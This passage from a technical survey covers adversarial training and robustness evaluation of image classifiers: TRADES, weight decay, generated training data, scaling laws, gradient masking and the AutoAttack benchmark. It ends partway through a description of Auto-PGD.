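Zhang and colleagues reported 56.6% accuracy for TRADES under 20-step PGD, compared with 45.8% for the method of Mądry and colleagues. But the released TRADES code lowers the learning rate at epoch 75 and stops at epoch 76, close to the peak in robust accuracy. When Rice and colleagues trained with TRADES to the end, robust accuracy fell to 49.4%. Ordinary PGD training, stopped at its best, reached 57.7% with the same type of network as their TRADES run and the same attack as the TRADES experiments. Much of the apparent progress had come from comparing a network stopped near its peak with one trained well past it.

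TRADES still has a small advantage over PGD training when both stop early. Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2020), in *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*, trained a WideResNet-28-10 (28 layers, each ten times the normal width) with each of three losses and tested the results with stronger attacks. PGD training reached 50.8% robust accuracy, and TRADES and MART both reached 51.9%. The standard deviation over ten runs of PGD training was 0.23 points, so a gain of 1.1 is probably real. With 500,000 extra images, TRADES kept its lead of about a point, but MART no longer did better than PGD training.

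### Routine settings that change the result

The experiments differed in more than stopping time. Pang, Yang and colleagues compared the settings of more than 20 published methods in *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* (2020) and found three different values for weight decay alone. Weight decay, another name for the ℓ2 penalty, shrinks every weight slightly at each update. Pang and colleagues varied this and other settings one at a time on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, each time keeping the version of the network that did best against PGD. They used a ResNet-18 to test optimisers and a WideResNet-34-10 to test the other settings.

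| Change of setting | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Weight decay, 0.0001 to 0.0005 | 85.9% to 86.1% | 46.4% to 52.2% |
| Weight decay, 0.0002 to 0.0005 | 86.1% to 86.1% | 48.7% to 52.2% |
| Optimiser, Adam to gradient descent with momentum | 83.2% to 82.5% | 44.0% to 48.5% |
| Batch normalisation during the attack, training to evaluation mode | 86.1% to 87.4% | 52.2% to 51.9% |
| Activation function, ReLU to Softplus | 86.1% to 86.6% | 52.2% to 52.7% |
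| Label smoothing, none to 0.2 | 86.1% to 86.1% | 52.2% to 53.0% |

Changing the weight decay affects robust accuracy more than most new losses do, and it barely changes clean accuracy. It also complicates comparing early-stopped PGD training with TRADES, because Rice and colleagues used a value of 0.0005 for PGD training while the original TRADES experiments used 0.0002. When Pang and colleagues retrained TRADES with the higher value, its accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 50.9% to 53.8%, compared with 52.2% for PGD training.

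Batch normalisation rescales the values inside a network by their mean and variance. In training mode it takes these from the current batch, and in evaluation mode from running averages. If the network stays in training mode during the attack, every intermediate attacked image also enters the running averages that the finished network uses. Pang and colleagues tried switching to evaluation mode during the attack on six designs. Clean accuracy rose by 0.9 to 1.9 points, and accuracy under AutoAttack changed by at most 0.34 points.

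The effect of one training setting can also depend on another. When Pang and colleagues raised the batch size from 128 to 512 images, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 56.6% to 50.2%, but it recovered to 55.5% when they also raised the learning rate in proportion. Most of the drop came from a learning rate poorly matched to the larger batch, so comparing batch sizes at a fixed learning rate would be misleading.

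Gowal and colleagues found that averaging the weights during training added 1.4 points without extra data and 0.7 with it. The averaged network also stayed at its peak for about 25 epochs, which makes the exact stopping time less important. The smooth activation function SiLU added about a point, but other smooth functions did not help consistently. Combining TRADES, weight averaging and SiLU brought a WideResNet-34-20 to 56.8%, three points above the previous best for that design. Moving to a WideResNet-70-16, with 267 million weights instead of 186 million, added only 0.3 points.

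A fair comparison of methods needs the same network, data, weight decay, schedule and rule for choosing the final model, with the learning rate tuned for each method. Without these controls, a gain of one or two points is weak evidence that one method is better.

### Perturbing the weights as well as the images

Adversarial weight perturbation (AWP), from *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* (2020), acts on robust overfitting directly. It looks for weights whose loss stays low even after someone nudges them in a harmful direction:

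$$\min_{w}\;\max_{v}\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\;\max_{\delta_i\in\mathcal{S}} L(w+v,\;x_i+\delta_i,\;y_i)$$

Here w stands for the weights, v for the change to them, and n for the number of images. One update goes as follows.

1. Attack the batch with PGD, using the current weights.
2. Hold the attacked images fixed, compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, and move the weights up the gradient, so that the loss rises. In each layer, the length of this move is a small fixed fraction of the length of the layer's weight vector.
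3. Compute the gradient again on the same images at the shifted weights.
4. Undo the shift, and use this new gradient for an ordinary update of the original weights.

Suppose a layer has two weights, (3, 4), so its weight vector has length 5. If the fraction is 1%, the weights move a distance of 0.05. If the gradient points along (0.6, −0.8), they move to (3.03, 3.96), and the program computes the gradient for the update there. With ten-step PGD, this adds one pass to the eleven already needed.

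Adversarial weight perturbation (AWP) rests on the idea that a network which has memorised its training images often sits in a narrow dip of the loss, where a small change to the weights raises the loss sharply. AWP favours wide, flat regions, which tend to generalise better. *Robust Weight Perturbation for Adversarial Training* (2022) found that most of AWP's gain came from suppressing robust overfitting. Small weight perturbations improved the best checkpoint somewhat, while large ones made it worse.

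The RobustBench scores fit that explanation. Without extra data, the AWP entry with a WideResNet-34-10 reaches 56.2%, compared with 53.8% for the TRADES network that Pang and colleagues retrained. With extra data, the AWP entry with a WideResNet-28-10 reaches 60.0%, only half a point above robust self-training without AWP. A network trained on ten times as many images overfits less, so AWP has less overfitting to suppress.

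### Why robust learning needs more data

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, proved that robust learning can need far more examples than ordinary learning, whatever the algorithm or type of model. In their Gaussian model, the label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability and the input has d dimensions:

$$x = y\,\theta + \sigma z$$

The unknown vector θ has length √d, each component of z is standard normal noise, and σ is at most a small constant times the fourth root of d. One labelled example is then enough to learn a classifier with a low clean error. When σ is at the top of this range and the attacker may change every component by ε, any algorithm that gets fewer than about

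$$n \approx \frac{\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}}{\log d}$$

examples, up to a constant factor, does hardly better than guessing.

A calculation shows why robustness requires extra training examples. In this case, the data have 10,000 dimensions, every component of θ is +1 or −1, and σ is 5. A simple classifier averages yx over its training examples and uses the result as its weight vector. With a single example, the score of a new input has a mean of 10,000 in the right direction and a standard deviation of about 2,550, so the classifier is right more than 99.9% of the time. But its weights are mostly noise, with an average magnitude of about 4.1. An attacker with ε = 0.5 can therefore shift the score by 0.5 × 4.1 × 10,000, or about 20,000, and reverse almost every answer.

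The noise in the weights mostly cancels on a clean input, but an attacker can make all of it add up. Averaging nine examples cuts the noise in each weight to a third, which lowers the average magnitude of the weights to about 1.6 and the attacker's shift to about 7,800. The classifier is then right about 99% of the time under attack.

Eight of the nine examples do not need labels, since the classifier trained on one example can label the rest almost perfectly. Zhai, Cai and colleagues (2019) made the general argument in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data*. They separated ordinary accuracy, which needs labels, from stability under attack, which does not, much as TRADES does. They concluded that, with enough unlabelled data, robust learning can be almost as easy as ordinary learning.

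In some theoretical models, more data does not help. *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* (2020) cites a proof by Chen and colleagues that a larger training set can widen the gap between a robust and an ordinary model, and argues that more data can even reduce a robust model's accuracy on clean data. On CIFAR-10, however, extra data has helped considerably.

### From unlabelled photographs to generated images

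In 2019, Carmon and colleagues and a team including Alayrac and Uesato both took extra images from 80 Million Tiny Images, a large collection of small photographs from the web. According to Gowal and colleagues, the procedure removes duplicates of test images, then scores every remaining photograph with an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier. Robust self-training then uses the highest-scoring photographs for each class as its unlabelled images.

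Gowal and colleagues tested how the choice of extra training images affects robust accuracy, using PGD training and a WideResNet-28-10. Robust accuracy was 50.8% without extra images and 58.4% with the 500,000 selected by Carmon and colleagues. When Gowal and colleagues repeated the selection with another classifier, it was 57.3% with 200,000 images, 59.1% with 500,000 and 58.9% with a million. Lower-ranked images are less likely to belong to any of the ten classes, so at some point adding more stops helping. Drawing 70% of each batch from the extra images instead of half added almost another percentage point.

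Generated images avoid this limit on supply. A diffusion model learns to turn random noise into pictures in a series of small steps, and can produce as many as the user wants. Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues trained robust networks on 100 million such images in 2021, and Wang, Pang and colleagues used a better diffusion model in 2023. Researchers usually measure the quality of generated images with the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares their statistics with those of real images. A lower FID means better images. RobustBench does not count generated images as extra data, although it lists how many each network used.

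### One architecture with four sets of training data

RobustBench lists the WideResNet-70-16 with all of these kinds of data, on CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255:

| Extra training images | Work | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Gowal and colleagues, 2020 | 85.29% | 57.14% |
| Real photographs | Gowal and colleagues, 2020 | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| 100 million generated | Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues, 2021 | 88.74% | 66.10% |
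| 50 million from a better generator | Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2023 | 93.25% | 70.69% |

Robust accuracy rose by 13.6 points with the network's size and basic design fixed, so a larger network can't explain the progress. The last two rows suggest that the quality of generated images matters more than their number. A WideResNet-28-10 shows the same pattern, reaching 63.4% with 100 million of the older images and 67.3% with only 20 million of the newer ones.

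The table does not isolate the effect of the data, because the training procedures also differ. Gowal and colleagues used different learning-rate schedules and batch sizes even for the two networks in their 2020 work. Their standard schedules also differ in length, presenting about 10 million attacked images without extra data and 20 million with it. Wang, Pang and colleagues trained for 2,000 epochs, or about 100 million images. The effects of longer training and more data are hard to separate in any case, since robust overfitting would cancel much of the benefit of training longer on the original 50,000 images.

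Wu, Song and colleagues ran a better controlled experiment in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*. They trained the same network for 1,000 epochs each time and changed only the proportion of generated images in the training data. Accuracy under 40-step PGD was 56.9% with no generated images, 73.8% with 90% generated images and 73.6% with only generated images. They did not stop training early, so robust overfitting probably accounts for part of the 17-point difference.

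### Scaling laws and the limit they predict

To find out how far more data and larger networks could go, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained more than 200 networks. They fitted the loss on attacked and clean test images with the formula

$$L(N, D) = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E$$

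where N is the number of weights, D is the number of training images, and E is the loss that would remain with an unlimited amount of both. B and E depend on the FID of the images. Bartoldson and colleagues first fitted the formula to 40 networks trained on images from one generator, then used images of three other qualities to find the effect of FID. It went on to predict the loss accurately for two sets of images that they had left out of the fit.

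The amount of computation is proportional to N × D, so the formula gives a best balance between N and D for any given amount. With good images, ten times the computation should go into a network about three times as large and about 3.3 times as many images. By this rule, the WideResNet-70-16 of Wang, Pang and colleagues was too large for the number of images used to train it. Bartoldson and colleagues tested this prediction by using the same amount of computation to train a WideResNet-82-8, which is less than a third of the size, and it reached 71.59% robust accuracy. Their largest network, a WideResNet-94-16, was trained on 500 million images drawn from 300 million different ones and reached 73.71%, the top result in the April 2026 version of RobustBench.

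The fit also predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, even with perfect generated images. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading chips of 2024. That is hundreds of millions of times the computation behind their record. Extrapolating this far gives a rough guide at best, and it assumes that the kind of network and the training method stay the same.

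Three members of the research team tested whether people could do better than the prediction. They looked at the 2,629 attacked test images that their best network had misclassified, and on average they named the original class in about 64% of cases. Assuming that the researchers and GPT-4 would also have recognised every image the network got right, accuracy on the full test set would be 90.46% for the researchers and 85.31% for GPT-4.

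Bartoldson and colleagues judged that 727 of the images no longer showed their original class. In 39% of these, the network and most of the people chose the same wrong class. A change of 8/255 can therefore change the correct answer, at least when the attack targets a very robust network. Excluding all 727 images raises the network's robust accuracy to 79.49%.

The match between the two estimates of 90% is weaker support than it looks. The raters were few and belonged to the team. The attack was designed to fool the network, so their score doesn't measure how people would do against an attack designed to fool people. They also misclassified more than a tenth of the clean originals, so the attack did not cause all of their errors. The images do show that 100% is the wrong target for this benchmark, but the true ceiling could well be a few points from 90%.

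### The best results so far

Wu and colleagues reported the highest robust accuracy for CIFAR-10 in the work covered here, 74.97%, at the AAAI conference in 2025. They used a vision transformer, a network that cuts an image into small patches and learns how the patches relate to each other. Its clean accuracy of 95.76% is about a point higher than that of the ordinary network on RobustBench, though an ordinary transformer trained on the same extra data might do better still. Wu and colleagues ran AutoAttack themselves, and the April 2026 leaderboard does not include their network.

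An AutoAttack score alone is not enough to rank models by robustness. MeanSparse, which adds a filtering step to the WideResNet-94-16 of Bartoldson and colleagues, scores 75.28% under AutoAttack but only 73.10% under an attack that accounts for that step.

Wu and colleagues compared their result with an earlier record of 71.07%, which makes the advantage of transformers look larger than it is. Their best network trained for 10,000 epochs, or about 500 million images, as many as the WideResNet that reached 73.71%. A smaller transformer reached 71.31% after 2,000 epochs, only 0.6 points above the WideResNet-70-16 of Wang, Pang and colleagues. Training the smaller transformer for 6,000 epochs without early stopping raised its result to 72.52%, so robust overfitting had not set in with 50 million generated images.

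The choice of optimiser may help explain why transformers did poorly in earlier work. The smaller transformer reached only 75.1% clean accuracy with the gradient descent method that suits WideResNets, and 94.4% with a newer optimiser called Lion. The largest transformer also reached 86.06% on CIFAR-10 with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, and 44.07% on CIFAR-100 with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. These were 1.1 and 1.4 points above the previous records that Wu and colleagues cite.

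Transformers already led the RobustBench ranking for ImageNet when Wu and colleagues wrote. ImageNet scores are not comparable with CIFAR-10 scores, because ImageNet has far more classes and the ImageNet experiments described above used a budget of 4/255 or less. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted their scaling laws only to WideResNets on CIFAR-10, and they say transformers on ImageNet still need testing.

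## How robustness tests go wrong and how to notice

When an attack on an image fails, either the network has no adversarial example within the budget or the attack has missed one. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2018) defines a model's "obscurity" to an attack as the true worst-case loss minus the loss the attack reaches. Nobody can compute this gap exactly for a large network, but a stronger attack gives a lower bound on it. If a classifier has 75% accuracy under the published attack and 10% under a new one, the published figure was at least 65 percentage points too high.

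### How often published claims failed

Gaps of that size were common. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined all nine defences at the 2018 ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, that were claimed to have white-box robustness but came without a proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, their term for gradient masking that follows from the design of a defence. They broke six of these completely and one partly. The other two defences were both forms of adversarial training. Because the nine were not chosen for looking weak, seven in nine is a fair estimate of how often such claims failed at that conference.

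Researchers responded by testing their own defences with adaptive attacks, which are designed for the particular defence. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) report in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that the share of defences tested this way rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They attacked thirteen recent defences from three leading conferences and substantially lowered the accuracy of every one, although nearly all had already been tested with adaptive attacks.

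Tramèr and colleagues broke all thirteen defences they tested, but they chose each one to illustrate a different idea, so the result does not estimate the failure rate for the field. It does show that adaptive tests by the people who propose a defence can be far too weak. Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques, and their attacks were simpler than the ones in the original papers.

### Too few steps, too few starts, or steps of the wrong length

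An attack with too few steps stops while the loss is still rising. The tester can detect this by adding steps and checking whether accuracy keeps falling.

The best-known case is adversarial logit pairing, which Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow proposed in *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (2018). The method penalises the distance between a network's logits for a clean image and for its attacked version. Logits are the raw class scores that the softmax function turns into probabilities. The paper claimed 27.9% accuracy on ImageNet, with a budget of 16/255, against attacks that aim for a randomly chosen wrong class, compared with 1.5% for PGD training.

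In *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018) lowered accuracy considerably just by raising the number of PGD steps in the published test code from 20 to 100. Their own version of PGD, run for up to 1,000 steps, reduced accuracy to 0.6% and produced the chosen wrong class for 98.6% of images. When any wrong class counted as a success, accuracy was 0.1%. The loss surface near the images was sometimes bumpier and lower than that of an ordinary network, so the attack needed more steps, but at this budget the network was no more robust than an undefended one. Kannan and colleagues replied that their figures came from different models, which they had not released, so strictly the re-test refutes the robustness claim only for the released models.

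Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, recommend checking that an attack does no better with twice as many steps. White-box attacks usually converge within 100 to 1,000 steps at a budget of 8/255 and a step size of 1/255, but the paper mentions cases that needed a million.

Step length matters as much as the number of steps. One of the thirteen defences trains several networks to disagree about the wrong classes. The original evaluation used ten steps, each one tenth of the budget. Such an attack can just reach the edge of the budget from the clean image, but often not from a random start. This probably explains why PGD did worse in the original results than a nearly identical attack that starts from the clean image. If the steps are too long, the attack jumps back and forth over the peak of the loss. Plotting the loss against the number of steps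 for a single image shows both faults.

An attack can also converge on a poor local maximum. Tramèr and colleagues report that running an attack from several random starts per image can raise its success rate by 10% or more, and Carlini and colleagues recommend at least ten starts.

### A loss that gives the attack no direction

PGD follows the gradient of a loss, and cross-entropy can lose its gradient through rounding alone. Take a network with two classes that gives a picture of a cat a logit of 110 for "cat" and 0 for "dog". The softmax function gives "dog" a probability of about e⁻¹¹⁰, or 1.7 × 10⁻⁴⁸. The smallest positive number in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic is about 1.4 × 10⁻⁴⁵, so the computer stores a zero. With two classes, the gradient of the cross-entropy with respect to the pixels is

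$$\nabla_x L = p_{\text{dog}}\,\nabla_x\,(z_{\text{dog}} - z_{\text{cat}})$$

where z stands for a logit and p for a probability. If the stored probability is zero, so is every component of the gradient. The sign of zero is zero, and PGD leaves the image where it is, however many steps it takes. Suppose that some change within the budget would reduce the gap between the logits by 130. The image then has an adversarial example, but the test counts it as robust.

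The tiny probability would be harmless in exact arithmetic, because PGD uses only the sign of the gradient. The attack therefore needs a loss that avoids the rounding. One option is the margin loss, z_dog − z_cat, whose gradient doesn't contain the probability. Another is to divide the logits by 10 before the softmax. The gap then shrinks to 11, the probability of "dog" rises to 1.7 × 10⁻⁵, and the gradient has the correct signs again. Dividing all logits by the same number doesn't change which is largest, so the attack still targets the same classifier.

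Smaller gaps also weaken the attack. At a gap of 18, the probability of "cat" rounds to exactly 1. Software that computes the gradient for the "cat" logit as p_cat − 1 then gets zero, so the attack raises the score for "dog" without lowering the score for "cat".

Tramèr and colleagues found extreme logits in a defence that trains a network to place each image's internal features near a fixed centre for its class. The largest logit was typically near 0 and the others near −200. Dividing the logits by a constant lowered accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 from 24% to 18%. Rescaling should not help an attack, so this drop was a warning sign. They then replaced the attack's cross-entropy loss with an objective that moved each image's features directly towards the centre of a wrong class. This cut accuracy to under 0.5% at a perturbation budget of 0.031.

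An attack can also fail when its loss has a good gradient, because following the gradient may not lead to a successful adversarial example. In Robey and colleagues' example, the change with the highest cross-entropy leaves the label correct. The same problem arises with defences that detect adversarial examples. One detector among the thirteen adds random noise to an image and rejects the image if the differences between its logits shift too much. PGD examples stand out because the network is unusually confident about them. Attacks that look for the smallest successful change produce examples that stand out for the opposite reason, since they lie so close to the decision boundary that noise flips the label.

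The original evaluation of the detector included an adaptive attack that averaged over the noise but kept the usual loss. Tramèr and colleagues instead matched the logits of the attacked image to those of an ordinary image from another class. This always fooled the classifier, and the detector caught 17% of the examples, compared with a claimed 71.4%. When they also averaged over the noise, it caught none.

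### Gradients that are broken, random or vanishing

Athalye and colleagues sorted obfuscated gradients into three kinds and developed a countermeasure for each.

Shattered gradients are gradients that are missing or wrong because part of the defence has no useful derivative. For example, thermometer encoding replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 and 0.69 both become 1111110000, and a digit changes only when the value crosses a threshold such as 0.7. The derivative is therefore zero almost everywhere.

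Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) allows gradient-based attacks on defences that contain a non-differentiable step. The attack runs the real defence forwards to compute the loss, and replaces that step with a similar smooth function only when it computes the gradient. For thermometer encoding, the substitute rises gradually where the original jumps. For a step that cleans up an image, the substitute can be a function that returns its input unchanged. The resulting gradient is slightly wrong, so the attack may need more iterations. On CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.031, thermometer encoding without adversarial training had 50% accuracy under the original paper's attack and 0% under BPDA.

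Stochastic gradients come from defences with random parts. One resizes each image by a random amount and adds a random border before classifying it. Its authors attacked a small, fixed set of sizes and borders and measured 32.8% accuracy on ImageNet. They considered an attack on the full range computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues drew fresh random choices at every step and followed the average gradient, a method called expectation over transformation (EOT). This reduced accuracy to 0.0%.

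Randomness in a classifier can make an attack look too strong. Tramèr and colleagues tested a randomised classifier that mislabelled even unaltered test images 5% to 10% of the time. At 5%, an attacker who submits the same clean image 20 times has a 64% chance of getting at least one error. They therefore counted an attack as successful only if the classifier was wrong ten times out of ten.

Vanishing or exploding gradients arise when a defence feeds its output back into itself many times. PixelDefend, for example, repeatedly adjusts an image to make it more typical of the training data before classifying it. The PixelDefend paper described differentiating through the whole chain as impractical, and claimed 46% accuracy on CIFAR-10. BPDA reduced this to 9%. Athalye and colleagues also describe rewriting the input in terms of other variables, so that the attack searches only among images that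 such a loop would leave unchanged.

Uesato and colleagues reduced a version of PixelDefend to about 10% accuracy with SPSA, an attack that needs no gradient from the network. SPSA shifts every pixel up or down at random by a small amount and compares the resulting loss with the loss from the opposite shift. Averaging many of these comparisons estimates the gradient, and the attack follows this estimate as PGD would follow the exact gradient. SPSA measures the change in loss over a finite distance, so it can work where the exact gradient at a point is useless.

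One of the thirteen defences breaks the gradient on purpose. It keeps only the k largest values in each layer and sets the rest to zero, so tiny changes to the image alter which values survive and make the loss jump. Tramèr and colleagues first raised the number of PGD steps from 40 to 400, but the loss only fluctuated and the attack succeeded more or less by chance. They then estimated the average slope around each image from 20,000 randomly perturbed copies. Attacking with this estimate cut accuracy at 8/255 from a claimed 13.1% to 0% for the ordinary version of the network.

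Gradient masking leaves traces in the results, and Athalye and colleagues list five:

- One-step attacks do better than attacks with many steps.
- Black-box attacks do better than white-box attacks.
- Attacks with an unlimited budget don't succeed on every image.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks missed.
- A larger budget doesn't make attacks more successful.

None of these signs of masking can occur if the white-box attack is close to the true worst case. The list may not cover every case of masking.

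### Attacks that leave out part of the defence

Many defences process the image before an ordinary network classifies it. If a tester builds adversarial examples for the network alone and then passes them through the complete defence, the test measures only whether those particular examples still fool the network after the processing.

Liao and colleagues trained a network, the denoiser, to remove adversarial changes from images and won a 2017 competition against more than 100 black-box attacks. Their "white-box" test used adversarial examples computed against the classifier alone. Uesato and colleagues replicated the defense on ImageNet and measured 75% accuracy under that test at a budget of 2/255. Because the denoiser is a neural network with an ordinary gradient, they could also run PGD on the denoiser and classifier together, and accuracy fell to 0%.

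Detectors also need to be tested with attacks designed to evade them. Uesato and colleagues used a generative model to flag images with low likelihood, setting the threshold to flag 1% of clean images. The detector flagged 99.7% of ordinary PGD examples. They then ran PGD on a combined loss that favored both a wrong label and a high likelihood under the generative model, and the detector flagged none of the resulting examples. The model assigned these examples higher likelihoods than it assigned the original photographs.

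An attack must account for every part of the defence, but it need not weight them equally. One of the thirteen defences is a complicated classifier that combines four quantities into a score for each class. Tramèr and colleagues found that only one of the four varied much between classes. PGD on that quantity alone cut accuracy to below 5% on both MNIST and CIFAR-10, while the original paper's attacks on the whole classifier had left some accuracy on CIFAR-10 even at three times the budget.

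### Averages that hide the worst case

A tester who runs several attacks should count an image as robust only if it withstands all of them. Suppose a network classifies ten clean images correctly, attack A breaks images 1 to 4 and attack B breaks images 4 to 7. Accuracy is 60% under each attack, so both the average and the worse of the two results are 60%. But only images 8, 9 and 10 withstand both, so robust accuracy is at most 30%. If c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the figure to report is

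$$\operatorname*{mean}_{x}\;\min_{a}\; c\big(a(x)\big)$$

where a runs over the attacks. Carlini and colleagues note that in practice the strongest single attack often comes close to this value, so a large difference suggests that none of the attacks works properly.

The same rule applies to restarts, target classes and steps. One of the thirteen defences, with a reported accuracy of 57% on CIFAR-10, trains a set of networks whose combined outputs form an error-correcting code. Its implementation took logarithms and exponentials in an order that made the gradients unstable. Tramèr and colleagues removed those operations and used a margin loss, which lowered accuracy to just under 20%. Accuracy fell below 5% when they then attacked each image towards all nine wrong classes from five random starts and counted it as broken if any step of any of the 45 runs changed the label.

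### Why adversarial training mostly held up

The re-tests of 2018 barely changed the figures for PGD training. Uesato and colleagues used SPSA to attack a PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network. The network's accuracy was 51% under SPSA and 47% under PGD, and SPSA succeeded where PGD had failed on only 0.2% of images. Brendel, Rauber and colleagues (2019), in *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation*, introduced an attack that starts from a distant misclassified image and follows the decision boundary towards the clean one. On Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, it beat a carefully tuned PGD attack by only 0.1 points.

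The MNIST network fared worse. At a budget of 0.33, slightly above the 0.3 used in training, its accuracy was 60.1% under PGD and 49.1% under the new attack. The thresholds in its first layer probably weaken the gradient.

This is partly because PGD training adds nothing to the network that could break the gradient. Uesato and colleagues also point out that the method depends on finding adversarial examples quickly, and gradient-free attacks are orders of magnitude too slow for that. So if a network responds well to adversarial training, a tester can usually attack it efficiently too. But a network can still learn to mask its gradients, as happens in catastrophic overfitting.

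Careful testing by the original researchers also helped. Athalye and colleagues note that Mądry and colleagues had checked for all five signs of gradient masking. Cascade adversarial training, the other survivor from ICLR 2018, trains partly on examples made for an earlier network. It was a weak defence, but the claim made for it stood because it was accurate. Its developers had used a strong attack and claimed only 16% accuracy at a budget of 0.015, where PGD training gives over 70%.

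Several variants of adversarial training did not survive:

| Training | Data and budget | Claimed | Re-tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 47.0% | 44.7% |
| With thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10, 0.031 | 80% | 30% |
| With only the k largest values kept | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 50.0% | 0.16% |
| Adversarial logit pairing | ImageNet, 16/255 | 27.9% | 0.6% |

The first row gives the best outside result that Brendel and colleagues knew of in 2019. In the next two rows, the added component made the network less robust than PGD training alone. The component hampers the training attack, so the network trains on weak adversarial examples and does not learn to withstand strong ones. The original results for thermometer encoding had already shown a clear sign of this problem, because adversarial examples from another network cut accuracy to 67%, well below the 80% under the white-box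 attack.

Adversarial logit pairing adds no such component, but Engstrom and colleagues found that it departs from the min-max objective. It applies the ordinary loss to clean images, and its training attack steers each image towards one chosen wrong class instead of raising the loss as far as possible. TRADES also pairs the outputs for clean and attacked images but holds up under AutoAttack, so the pairing can't be the whole problem. The training attack is a more likely cause, since TRADES searches for the change that maximizes its penalty.

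### An ordered checklist

Carlini and colleagues compiled a long list of checks for the most common faults. The order below is based on their advice and the re-tests.

1. State the norm, the budget and what the attacker knows. Assume that the attacker knows everything except random numbers that the defence draws afresh each time.
2. Inspect the logits and pixel gradients for a few images. If the logits are very far apart or the gradients are zero, change the loss.
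3. Attack the complete defence, from pixels to label. Use smooth substitutes for parts without a useful derivative, and average over random parts.
4. Switch off the defence or fix its random choices, and confirm that the attack now succeeds. If it still fails, the attack is faulty.
5. Raise the budget until accuracy reaches zero. Accuracy should never rise on the way.
6. Double the steps, vary their length and add random starts until accuracy stops falling.
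7. Run attacks that ought to be weaker: FGSM, at least 10,000 random changes per image, examples from a similar network, a gradient-free attack, and an attack that sees only the final label. Compare the results image by image. If these break many images that the main attack missed, improve the main attack.
8. Work out why the main attack fails on the remaining images, and design an attack around the answer. Try any new attack on a defence that others have already broken.
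9. Report the worst result for each image and the clean accuracy. Publish the attack settings, the code and the exact weights behind the figures.

A defence can pass several of these checks and still be weak. If the gradient is exactly zero, PGD never moves the image from its starting point, so doubling the steps changes nothing. Gradient-free attacks on the cross-entropy fail here too, because the loss still rounds to zero after small changes to the image. They also do poorly against randomised defences.

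Resisting adversarial examples made for another network is weak evidence that a defence works. Tramèr and colleagues estimate that even the best such attacks usually succeed less than half the time, so they can't disprove a claim of less than about 50% accuracy. Testing against many attacks may add little too, because several popular ones are closely related to PGD and tend to fail together.

People can also misread a check. The researchers who used error-correcting codes plotted accuracy against the budget, saw it drop, and concluded that their defence did not mask gradients. But accuracy was still nearly 40% at a budget of 0.5, which is enough for an attacker to turn every picture the same uniform grey. No classifier can then do better than the 10% expected from guessing among ten classes.

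Carlini and colleagues call their list neither necessary nor sufficient. They expect that some useless defences would pass every item, and they note that Mądry and colleagues' work does not satisfy them all. The eighth item is the most informative and the hardest to reduce to a routine. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, because no single strategy would have broken all thirteen defences.

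### Whether testing has improved

Code for defences became easier to obtain between 2018 and 2020. Only four of the nine defences from ICLR 2018 came with complete source code, while Tramèr and colleagues could obtain code for all thirteen they tested. Having the code saves a great deal of work, since Athalye and colleagues had spent five times as long rebuilding defences as attacking them. Independent checking remained rare, though. Carlini and colleagues estimated in 2019 that one paper re-tested earlier defences for every ten that proposed new ones.

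In *SoK*, Fenaux and Kerschbaum (2024) still saw no reliable standard for evaluating defences. They surveyed attacks on image classifiers and found that papers often describe the attacker's knowledge too loosely for anyone to compare results. An attacker without access to a model may have its training data or know how its owner trained it, but the label "black-box" doesn't distinguish these cases. Such information can make up for much of the missing access.

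Corrections to the reported robustness of adversarially trained image classifiers have become much smaller. AutoAttack is now the common minimum test for these networks, and adaptive attacks on MeanSparse and MixedNUTS lowered their scores only slightly further. The defences that lost 50 points or more in earlier re-tests mostly relied on a new component that hindered the attack, and any such component still needs to be tested with an attack designed for it.

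## Running and reporting a standard robustness test

A fixed set of attacks makes results comparable and catches common mistakes, but it cannot replace an attack designed for a particular defence. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, built AutoAttack as such a set, with no settings to tune. They proposed it as the minimum test for any new defence and did not claim that it was the strongest possible attack.

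AutoAttack runs two versions of PGD with different losses, then FAB, then Square Attack. Each attack is tried only on the images that the earlier ones failed to break, and an image counts as robust only if none of the four breaks it.

### How Auto-PGD sets its step size

PGD with a fixed step size tends to stall after a few steps, and its result depends heavily on that size. Auto-PGD starts with steps of twice the budget, long enough to cross the whole allowed range, and shortens them when progress slows. Each update combines three quarters of the new step with a quarter of the previous movement.

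With 100 steps, Auto-PGD checks its progress after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It halves the step size in either of two cases:

- Fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last check raised the loss.
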